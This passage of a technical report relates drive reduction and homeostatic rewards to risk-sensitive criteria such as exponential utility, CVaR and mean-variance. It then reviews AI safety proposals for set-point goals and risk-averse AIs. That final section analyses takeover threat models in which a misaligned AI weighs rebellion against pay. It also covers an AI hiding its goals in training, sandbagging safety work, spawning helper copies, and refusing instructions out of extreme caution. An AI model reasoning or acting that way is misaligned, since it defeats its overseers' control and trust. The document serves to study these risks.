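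This requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward stops working if the environment changes. If someone adds a first step worth 100, the final 4 should add only √104 − √100, or about 0.2, but the old reward still gives 2.

The designer can also require only that the reward make the desired policy optimal, without matching the full ranking of policies. For any deterministic stationary policy, a reward of 0 for the policy's own actions and −1 for all others does this. But the designer has to know the policy already, and the reward gives little guidance to an algorithm that doesn't reach the optimum, because it penalizes harmless and disastrous mistakes equally. Skalse and Abate require the reward to match the whole ranking because algorithms rarely find the best policy in complex environments.

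Many of the policies in question don't assign one fixed action to each state. The best policy for CVaR can depend on the total so far, and the robot with a collision limit did best by flipping a coin between two routes. No per-step reward can make a random policy the only best one, because every action that an optimal policy mixes must itself be optimal.

### Putting the total into the state

There is a more general solution, which is to make the internal state a running total. Let H start at H₀ and grow by each reward, and pay the agent for reductions in drive without discounting. Over a run of T steps,

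$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})\big) = D(H_0)-D(H_T) = D(H_0)-D(H_0+G)$$

The intermediate drives cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving the first drive minus the last. The agent can't change the first, D(H₀), so it maximises the expected utility of its return, with u(G) = −D(H₀ + G). A convex drive gives a concave utility. The designer can obtain any other utility by setting D = −u. For exponential utility, the drive is D(H) = exp(−βH), which has no set point because a higher H is always better.

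The four payment plans fit this, with a squared drive and the earlier stock that loses 5 a day. The late plan brings a reward of −25 on the first day and +25 on the second, and only the final squared deviations count. These average 0, 0, 0 and 100, the variances of the four returns. (If the average final stock missed the set point, the squared distance between the two would be added.)

Discounting breaks the match, because the later reward no longer cancels the earlier one in full:

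| Plan | Expected sum, γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late | 0 | −2.5 | −12.5 |
| Offsetting | 0 | −2.5 | −12.5 |
| All-or-nothing | −100 | −92.5 | −62.5 |

As γ falls, the agent cares more about the path and less about where the path ends.

Keramati and Gutkin see this concern for the path as a reason for animals to discount. They compare the agent to a walker who has an hour to get from one point on a hill to another and wants to stay low. If every metre down earns a reward and every metre up loses the same amount, all routes earn the same total. Discounting makes it better to descend early and stay at the bottom for as long as possible. Without discounting, an animal would be indifferent between a safe path and one that nearly killed it, provided both ended in the same state.

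The conclusion that discounting is necessary for stability holds only if the reward is the change in drive. If the agent is instead penalized at every step for the drive itself, its return depends on the path it takes even at γ = 1.

### Discounted totals and leaky stocks

A designer can also make the rewards express a utility of the discounted return. Ávila Pires and colleagues do this with their stock, which adds each reward and then divides by γ. Take the set point as 0, and suppose the drive satisfies D(γH) = αD(H) for some constant α. The reward is then

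$$D(H_t) - \alpha D(H_{t+1})$$

and the agent discounts it by α instead of γ. For a squared drive, α is γ², so an agent with γ = 0.9 would discount these rewards by 0.81. After T steps, the sum is D(H₀) − α^T D(H_T). The stock has grown by a factor of γ^(−T), which exactly offsets the α^T, and what remains is D(H₀) − D(H₀ + G).

Ávila Pires and colleagues equate this reward with the one Keramati and Gutkin designed. The two match only without discounting, because Keramati and Gutkin's reward has no α and a body doesn't rescale its energy at every step. If the stock stayed within fixed bounds, α^T would shrink the last term to almost nothing over a long run, and every policy would earn about D(H₀).

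Unlike a running total, real internal states can also decay or saturate. If only half of a deviation remains the next day, the late plan ends 2.5 away from the set point, for a final penalty of 6.25, although its total is certain. A full battery can't store more charge, so two runs with different totals can end at the same level. Drive reduction gives a utility of the return only to the extent that the internal state accurately tracks the return.

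This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which requires the new reward to depend on the same states as the old one, so a payment of 10 in a given state always earns the same amount. When the state includes the stock, a payment of 10 on the second day earns +25 if the first day paid nothing and −75 if it paid 10. The enlarged state also rules out most sequences, because the total can change only through the rewards received.

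### CVaR and mean-variance as drives

Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that even with the stock in the state, a per-step reward can't reproduce a criterion that isn't an expected utility. CVaR isn't an expected utility, but once the designer has found the right threshold, the agent only has to minimise the average shortfall of its return below that threshold. This shortfall is a drive with the threshold as its set point: it is zero above the set point and grows linearly below it.

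Ávila Pires and colleagues also suggest this one-sided drive for modelling animals, reasoning that a sated animal wouldn't work to make itself hungry again. An agent with this drive could be maximising CVaR if its body stored the total and its set point happened to be at the right level.

To match a mean-variance objective, the drive must be squared and applied to the total return. The policy with the best mean-variance score also minimises the expected squared distance between the total return and a set point 1/(2w) above that policy's own average. Xia and Yu's alternating algorithm in effect searches for this set point.

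### Caution as a worst case over models

Exponential utility and CVaR have another interpretation, in which the agent takes a plain average but under a pessimistic model of the world. Grand-Clément gives both versions. Let P be the agent's own probabilities and Q any alternative. Relative entropy measures how far Q is from P:

$$KL(Q,P) = \sum_{\omega} Q(\omega)\log\frac{Q(\omega)}{P(\omega)}$$

where ω runs over the possible outcomes. The entropic value is then

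$$\mathrm{Ent}_\beta(G) = \min_Q\Big\{E_Q[G] + \frac{1}{\beta}KL(Q,P)\Big\}$$

We can picture an adversary who picks Q to make the agent's average as low as possible, but has to pay the agent for distorting the odds. For the coin flip between 0 and 25 with β = 0.1, some of the adversary's options are:

| Chance of 25 under Q | Average | Charge for distortion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
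| 25% | 6.25 | 1.31 | 7.56 |
| 7.6% | 1.90 | 4.25 | 6.14 |
| 0 | 0 | 6.93 | 6.93 |

The lowest sum is 6.14, the same as the entropic value computed earlier. The adversary reaches it by multiplying each outcome's probability by exp(−βG) and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

Under CVaR, the adversary faces no penalty for changing the probabilities, but it can raise the probability of any outcome to at most 1/α times its original value. At α = 0.8, it can raise the chance of getting 0 from 50% to 62.5%, which lowers the average to 9.4. At α = 0.5, it can make getting 0 certain.

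This is why the two criteria treat small gambles differently. If we divide the stakes by ten, the entropic adversary gains less from distorting the odds and lowers the chance of winning only to 44%. The CVaR adversary at the 80% level still lowers it to 37.5%, because its limit doesn't depend on the stakes.

Grand-Clément also states the general theorem behind these examples, which is that every coherent risk measure is a worst case over some set of models. A measure that meets the same conditions except for scaling with the stakes is called concave, and its worst case may also include a penalty for each model. Mean-variance isn't monotone, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Writing mean-variance in the same form requires negative probabilities for outcomes more than 1/(2w) above the mean. For the free lottery ticket with w = 0.05, the 10% chance of winning becomes −80%.

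### The adversary over many steps

Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, describe the entropic version as a game for a class of control problems. At every step the controller chooses probabilities for the next state, and an adversary replaces them with others. The adversary incurs a penalty of 1/θ times the relative entropy between the two, so a larger θ reduces this penalty and makes the controller more cautious. The adversary's best reply multiplies the probability of each next state by the exponential of θ times the cost still to come.

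They credit Jacobson with showing that for linear systems with quadratic costs and normal noise, this game is equivalent to one without noise, in which the adversary pushes the system directly. In the one-step regulator, suppose the agent aims for a deviation of y and the adversary pushes it by w. The adversary chooses w to maximize the net penalty (y + w)² − w²/(2θs), where s is the noise variance. At θs = 0.25 the subtracted term is 2w², and the best push equals y. The deviation doubles and the net penalty is 4y² − 2y² = 2y², which is why the exponential agent put a weight of 2 on its deviation. At θs = 0.5 the subtracted term is only w². Unless y is zero, the adversary can then increase the net penalty without limit by pushing harder, so the problem breaks down.

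Relative entropy over a whole run splits into one term per step, so the entropic game can proceed step by step. CVaR's limit applies to the probability of the whole run, so an adversary who distorts the early steps has less room to distort the later ones. Nested CVaR sets a new limit at every step. For the forager with ten daily coin flips and a level of 50%, the adversary under CVaR of the total can at most double the probability of any run. Under nested CVaR, it can double the probability of a loss every day, which multiplies the probability of ten losses by 1,024 and makes them certain.

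These criteria therefore protect the agent against some errors in its model's probabilities, but not against outcomes the model leaves out, because the adversary can't give a positive probability to anything that P rules out. If a pump controller's model gives burst pipes zero probability, raising θ won't make the controller prepare for one.

### A sum of drives has an adversary who sets prices

An expected sum of drives is an average under the agent's own probabilities, with no adversary who can change the odds of what happens to the body. If the agent gives two models equal weight, it scores a policy by averaging the policy's scores under both, however bad one score is.

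But a convex drive does have a different worst-case reading. For a squared drive with its set point at 0,

$$H^2 = \max_{p\ge 0}\Big\{p\,|H| - \frac{p^2}{4}\Big\}$$

Here the adversary chooses a penalty rate p for each unit of deviation, which lowers its own objective by p²/4. Its best rate is 4 at a deviation of 2 and 8 at a deviation of 4, so each missing unit is penalized more when the agent is hungrier. This makes the agent avoid gambles over food, even though it treats its model as correct. Because the adversary sets each step's rate from that step's deviation alone, it cannot add a penalty when bad days occur together.

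The exception is again the case where H is the running total of reward. If D(H) = exp(−βH) and there is no discounting, drive reduction ranks policies exactly as the entropic value does, so it can also be interpreted as guarding against an adversary who distorts probabilities.

### Drive as surprise

Keramati and Gutkin propose another link between drives and probability. In information theory, the surprise of an event is minus the logarithm of its probability. The free-energy theory of the brain holds that organisms act to keep their surprise low, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the drive is the surprise of finding the organism in its present internal state:

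$$D(H) = -\ln p(H), \qquad p(H) \propto e^{-D(H)}$$

They interpret p as the species' evolved distribution of internal states. A squared drive corresponds, up to a constant that doesn't affect choices, to a normal distribution centred on the set point with variance ½.

The identity between drives and distributions doesn't by itself make an agent risk-averse. Almost any drive that grows with distance corresponds to some distribution, including the square-root drive, which makes an agent prefer gambles. For example, the heavy-tailed distribution with p proportional to 1/(1 + H²) gives the drive ln(1 + H²). The hungry agent at −4 then gets a reward of 1.22 from the certain meal of 2 and an average of 1.42 from the coin toss between 4 and nothing, so it gambles. Risk aversion requires a convex drive, and therefore a distribution whose logarithm is concave.

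Keramati and Gutkin also describe minimising surprise as a way for the organism to stay faithful to p. But an agent that minimises its average surprise wouldn't reproduce p if it could avoid it. With the squared drive, the agent's average drive is 0.5 if its internal states follow the normal distribution, and 0 if it stays at the set point. Average surprise is the relative entropy between the agent's occupancy of internal states and p, plus the entropy of that occupancy, which measures how spread out it is. To match p, the agent would have to minimise only the relative entropy, which is a curved function of occupancy.

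Penalising surprise also doesn't make the agent cautious about the total, because it still minimises an expected sum. Like the agent that minimised expected hazard, it is indifferent between a summed surprise of exactly 1 and a coin flip between 0 and 2.

### The equivalences and their conditions

| Objective | Related objective | Conditions | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted drive reduction | Discounted sum of drives | γ below 1, bounded drive, death doesn't stop the rewards | Exact |
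| Undiscounted drive reduction on a running total | Expected utility of the return, u(G) = −D(H₀ + G) | H records every reward in full | Exact |
| Drive reduction on the rescaled stock | Expected utility of the discounted return | D(γH) = αD(H); runs of fixed length, or a limit on the slope of D | Exact |
| One-sided straight-line drive on the total | CVaR | Set point at the best policy's value-at-risk | Exact for the best policy |
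| Squared drive on the total | Mean-variance | Set point 1/(2w) above the best policy's average return | Exact for the best policy |
| Reward volatility, divided by (1 − γ)² | Return variance | γ below 1 | Upper bound; exact if rewards are constant within each run |
| Entropic value | Mean minus β/2 times the variance | β small relative to the spread of returns | Approximation; exact for normal returns |
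| Expected summed hazard | Chance of dying | Small total hazard | Approximation |
| Exponential utility of summed hazard, θ = −1 | Chance of survival | Hazards defined by survival probabilities of exp(−c) | Exact |
| Entropic value | Worst case over models with a relative-entropy charge | β above 0 | Exact |
| CVaR | Worst case over reweightings of at most 1/α | None beyond a finite mean | Exact |
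| Drive | Surprise | exp(−D) has a finite total | Exact up to a constant |

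## Which kind of caution has been proposed for AI systems, and why?

AI safety researchers have proposed both kinds of caution as protection against systems that pursue a goal much further than their designers intended. The usual example is an AI that makes as many paperclips as it can, taking resources that people need. Roland Pihlakas proposes giving AI systems several goals with set points, so that making too many paperclips counts as a failure. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose making an AI risk-averse about its total wealth, whatever its other goals, so that people can afford to pay it to cooperate.

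### Several goals with set points

The first proposal takes its model from biology. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, point out that an organism has to avoid having too much of something as well as too little. Excess is bad for the very variable that the organism was increasing, quite apart from any side effects. The basic reward Pihlakas suggests is a weighted sum of squared distances:

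$$r = -\sum_i k_i\,(h_i^* - h_i)^2$$

With equal weights k, this is minus Keramati and Gutkin's drive for n = 2 and m = 1.

Squaring also makes the AI divide its effort. Suppose two goals are each 10 units short of their set points, and the AI can make up 10 units in total. If the penalty were the plain distance, every split would leave a total penalty of 10, and a slightly higher weight on one goal would make the AI neglect the other. With squared distances, an even split leaves a penalty of 50, while putting all the effort into one goal leaves 100.

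Some goals, such as earning money, have no natural set point. Pihlakas and Kuriakose recommend diminishing returns for these, for example by taking the logarithm of each total before adding. Their reasons have little to do with gambles. They use a squared penalty to remove the reward for excess and to stop one goal from crowding out the rest, although it also makes an agent avoid some gambles.

### Making cooperation more attractive than rebellion

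Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, consider an AI that is already misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Such an AI could work for people in return for payment, or try to take over. If it is risk-neutral and thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources.

Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend training AIs towards exponential utility, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion:

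$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$$

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, defined as its net worth plus the present value of its future payments. In this report's notation, β is 0.01 per dollar.

Suppose a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing. However large the prize for success, its utility can't exceed 1, so a 50% chance of it is worth at most 0.5. If the AI cooperates, it thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it x dollars. It cooperates if

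$$0.51\,\big(1 - e^{-0.01x}\big) > 0.5$$

which requires x to be above 100 × ln 51, or about 393.2. An offer of $394 therefore beats a 50% chance of the whole universe. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day has this present value.

More generally, if p is the chance of being paid and q the chance of a successful rebellion, the offer has to exceed (1/β) ln(p/(p − q)). For q = 50%:

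| Chance of being paid | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | $81 |
| 60% | $179 |
| 51% | $393 |
| 50.1% | $622 |
| 50% or less | No amount is enough |

The proposal depends on the AI believing that people are more likely to keep their promises than it is to win. The payment needed rises slowly as the two probabilities get closer, and once they are equal, no payment is enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payment wouldn't restrain an AI that was almost certain of victory. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal their real goals and help with safety research.

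Small payments could also discourage an AI from deliberately doing poor work. Suppose a safety task would reduce the AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while an AI with the utility function above would do the task for $1.99.

The value of β doesn't have to be exact. If it were one-millionth per dollar, the offer in the main example would rise to $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be affordable for very capable labour. If β is too high, the danger is that the AI steals a small amount it is almost sure to get. With β above about 0.07, it would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

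### Why existing wealth shouldn't matter

Thornley and MacAskill chose exponential utility because the AI's choices then don't depend on what it already has or on unrelated risks it faces. The AI's savings or an independent uncertain income multiply the exponential average of every option by the same factor, just as rewards already collected do, so they don't change the ranking.

One benefit of exponential utility is that the AI doesn't become bolder as it gets richer. Take a choice between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. An agent with logarithmic utility takes the $40 if it owns $10, but takes the gamble if it owns $1 million. The agent with exponential utility values the gamble at $38 in both cases, so it takes the $40.

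It also makes training easier, because a trainer can mark a choice as right or wrong without knowing how much the AI owns, how much it expects to earn, or whether it counts its copies' money as its own.

An agent with exponential utility that refuses a favourable gamble once also refuses any number of independent copies of it. Many other risk-averse agents would refuse the single gamble but accept a hundred copies, because the total is more predictable relative to its average. An AI of this second kind might use that argument to persuade itself, or its copies, to behave risk-neutrally.

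Delay does affect the AI's choices, however. Suppose the AI discounts at 10% a year and must choose between $40 and the even chance of $100, with either paid in ten years. In present value, the sure amount is $15.42 and the gamble is worth $17.43, so the AI plans to gamble. If it recalculates with the same β when the ten years are up, it takes the $40. It could avoid this reversal by always discounting back to the starting date, but then it would take more risk over time, and the $393 offer would have to rise to about $1,020 after ten years. Neither effect is large enough to undermine the proposal, though the AI is less consistent than the formula implies.

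Thornley and MacAskill also suggest a training method that uses the same cancellation as drive reduction on a running total. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the trainer pays the AI real money, choosing each payment so that the utility of the AI's wealth rises in proportion to its reward. Suppose each reward of 1 should add 0.1 to utility. Without discounting, and starting from zero wealth, the first three rewards bring payments of $10.54, $11.78 and $13.35. The payments grow because each extra dollar adds less utility. Over a whole run, the increases in utility add up to a multiple of the return, so the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest expected utility of wealth.

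This is neat, but it's unclear how much it would teach. The rewards are unchanged, so an AI that ignored the money and cared only about reward would do equally well in training.

### Do language models keep to a set point?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple text tasks. Each model did ten 100-step runs of each task and could see the full history of its actions and rewards.

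In the basic homeostatic task, the model chooses how much to add to a level that also changes at random and falls by 1 per step on average. Each unit it adds earns a reward of 1. If the level is more than 10 units from the set point, the model receives a penalty of 10 per unit of deviation. Both models mostly kept the level close to its set point.

With two independent levels, both models sometimes increased one far beyond its set point, often after dozens of sensible steps. In the most extreme run shown, GPT-4o mini added 325 units to one level at step 99, for a reward of 325 and a penalty of more than 100,000. That level finished 10,978 above its set point of 100. In a different task, where two totals had diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku put its entire allowance into one total from step 11 to the end. A reminder in the instructions to balance the goals helped but didn't prevent such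 failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes, including a tendency to copy recent actions and training that adds up rewards linearly, but the tests don't distinguish between them. The paper also gives no overall failure rates, and both models are far behind current ones. More importantly, the models received set points as instructions and feedback during the task, but had not been trained on homeostatic rewards. The results are good evidence that describing a bounded goal to a model isn't always enough, but they are little help in judging whether training with such goals would work. The tasks also never offered a choice between a safe option and a gamble.

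### Does risk aversion learned at low stakes carry over to high stakes?

Some current models are already risk-averse, though not in the way Thornley and MacAskill want. According to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 have a risk premium of about 5% at the lowest stakes and about 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5's rises from 10% to 24% over the same range, while two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stay close to risk-neutral. The risk premium of an agent with exponential utility would rise much faster with the stakes. If the agent would give up 5% of the average value of a coin flip between nothing and some prize to avoid the risk, it would give up 43% for a prize ten times larger and 93% for one a hundred times larger.

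Training would therefore have to change the models' attitudes, but trainers can't offer them a real chance to take over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, examined whether training on small gambles is enough. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on imaginary prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In each test, the safer option stood for cooperating with humans and the riskier one for rebelling.

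| Method | Safe choices at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Training on worked answers | About 70% |
| The same, with some questions whose best options tie | About 70% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. But the best versions of Qwen3-8B still chose to rebel in almost a third of cases, and the researchers conclude that the method isn't yet reliable enough to serve as a failsafe.

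The 98 orders of magnitude are less impressive than they sound, because when all the amounts are this large, a model can do well by choosing the option less likely to lose, without having learned anything like an exponential utility function. In one of the benchmark's medium-stakes questions, the first option has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000. The second has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000. The second is better by about $665,000 on average, but with β = 0.01 the possible loss outweighs everything else, so the right answer is the first option.

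Such a rule might be good enough for safety if the model also followed it outside multiple-choice questions. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave as if they had been given the description. The training used open-ended situations, without menus of options with stated probabilities.

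The researchers then changed the format of the test, for example by replacing numbers with words such as "likely" or by making the model act through a software tool. The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for versions trained on the original question format. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. After character training, the largest Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested its exact degree of risk aversion, so at least in that case, the model had learned general caution rather than the intended value of β.

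As a side effect, all four models also expressed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. If this reflected heavier discounting of real payments, it would raise the wage needed to keep an AI cooperative. At a discount rate of 1% a day, the AI would need almost $4 a day, instead of 10 cents, for its wages to have a present value of $394.

None of these experiments involved an AI that was hiding its goals. An AI that already wanted to take over could give risk-averse answers during training and rebel later. Thornley and MacAskill think this is less likely with risk aversion than with other training targets, because trainers can check the answers exactly and many degrees of risk aversion would work. The AI could keep a goal such as making paperclips, as long as it was risk-averse about the resources for pursuing that goal.

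A critic of *Risk-Averse AIs* finds it strange to expect that we could make a superintelligent AI risk-averse about paperclips but couldn't stop it from wanting paperclips. Thornley replies that success is uncertain, but likely enough to be worth pursuing, and more likely for AIs that aren't yet superintelligent. Another worry is that training could produce an AI that hides its goals and is too cautious to accept any deal. The overcautious Gemma model makes that worry harder to dismiss.

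### What set points leave unlimited

A set point limits how much of something an AI will pursue, but not how hard it will work to secure that amount. Suppose an AI's goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and there is a 1% chance that someone will steal them all. If the penalty is the square of the difference from 100, losing them all brings a penalty of 10,000, so the expected penalty is 100. Cutting the chance of theft to 0.01% lowers the expected penalty to 1, and cutting it further would always lower the penalty more.

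Critics of limited goals add that penalizing the AI for effort doesn't solve this. The AI could rent a server and run a copy of itself without the penalty. The copy would then guard the bin constantly, with almost no effort from the original.

Pihlakas disputes that a helper would have almost no downside for the AI, because an AI should have many goals, and a helper that used up resources would push some of those goals away from their set points. The AI should also be accountable for what its helper does, and the helper should have diminishing returns of its own. Also, someone who orders 100 paperclips usually wants to take them away, not to have them guarded forever.

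This answer works only if the designer has included a goal for whatever the helper would damage. If the designer left out other people's electricity supply, for example, the AI loses nothing by using all of it. The AI also has no reason to build a helper with limited goals unless its own objective gives it one. Pihlakas agrees that agents building stronger agents is an important problem, and presents homeostatic goals as necessary for safety but not sufficient.

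### What exponential utility leaves unlimited

Thornley and MacAskill's utility function limits the value of gains but not the harm of losses. Suppose an AI likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, and treats each blue one as a dollar gained and each red one as a dollar lost. An outcome with 2,000 red paperclips has a utility of about −485 million, while no number of blue ones has a utility above 1. The AI would therefore give up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

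An AI with this kind of risk aversion might refuse any instruction that slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill say that if an AI's only goal was human welfare, it might try to make humanity extinct to rule out a small chance of something worse. Their partial answer is that an AI can use its pay to make a catastrophe less bad, which matters to it almost as much as preventing one. If it expects to receive and spend its pay in 50% of catastrophes, it will follow instructions that double the risk, and at 90% it will accept a tenfold increase. But if the initial risk is tiny, an ordinary instruction could multiply it by a thousand, and the AI would need to expect to receive and spend its pay in more than 99.9% of catastrophes. They advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare, and think it works better in an AI that follows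 instructions within fixed limits.

An AI might also attempt a takeover to make the future more predictable. An AI that cares about the number of paperclips in the world would leave that number subject to other people's decisions if it cooperated, but not if it took over. Thornley and MacAskill add the same random variation to every outcome except a successful takeover, and suppose that a takeover would yield 1,000 extra paperclips. However large the variation is, the payment the AI requires to cooperate rises only from 392.95 to 393.18 paperclips' worth of resources.

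That result depends heavily on the variation being the same after cooperation as after a failed rebellion. Suppose the variation is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1,000 paperclips after a failed rebellion and 1,001 after cooperation. The exponential average is then about 10% worse after cooperation. This outweighs the AI's slightly better chance of being paid (51% rather than 50%), and no payment is large enough to make it cooperate. If the standard deviations were swapped, the AI would cooperate for a smaller payment than before. Even with a 90% chance of payment, a difference of about 2% between the standard deviations would still make the AI rebel. The problem doesn't arise for an AI that cares only about its own wealth, but Thornley and MacAskill designed the proposal for AIs whose other goals nobody knows.
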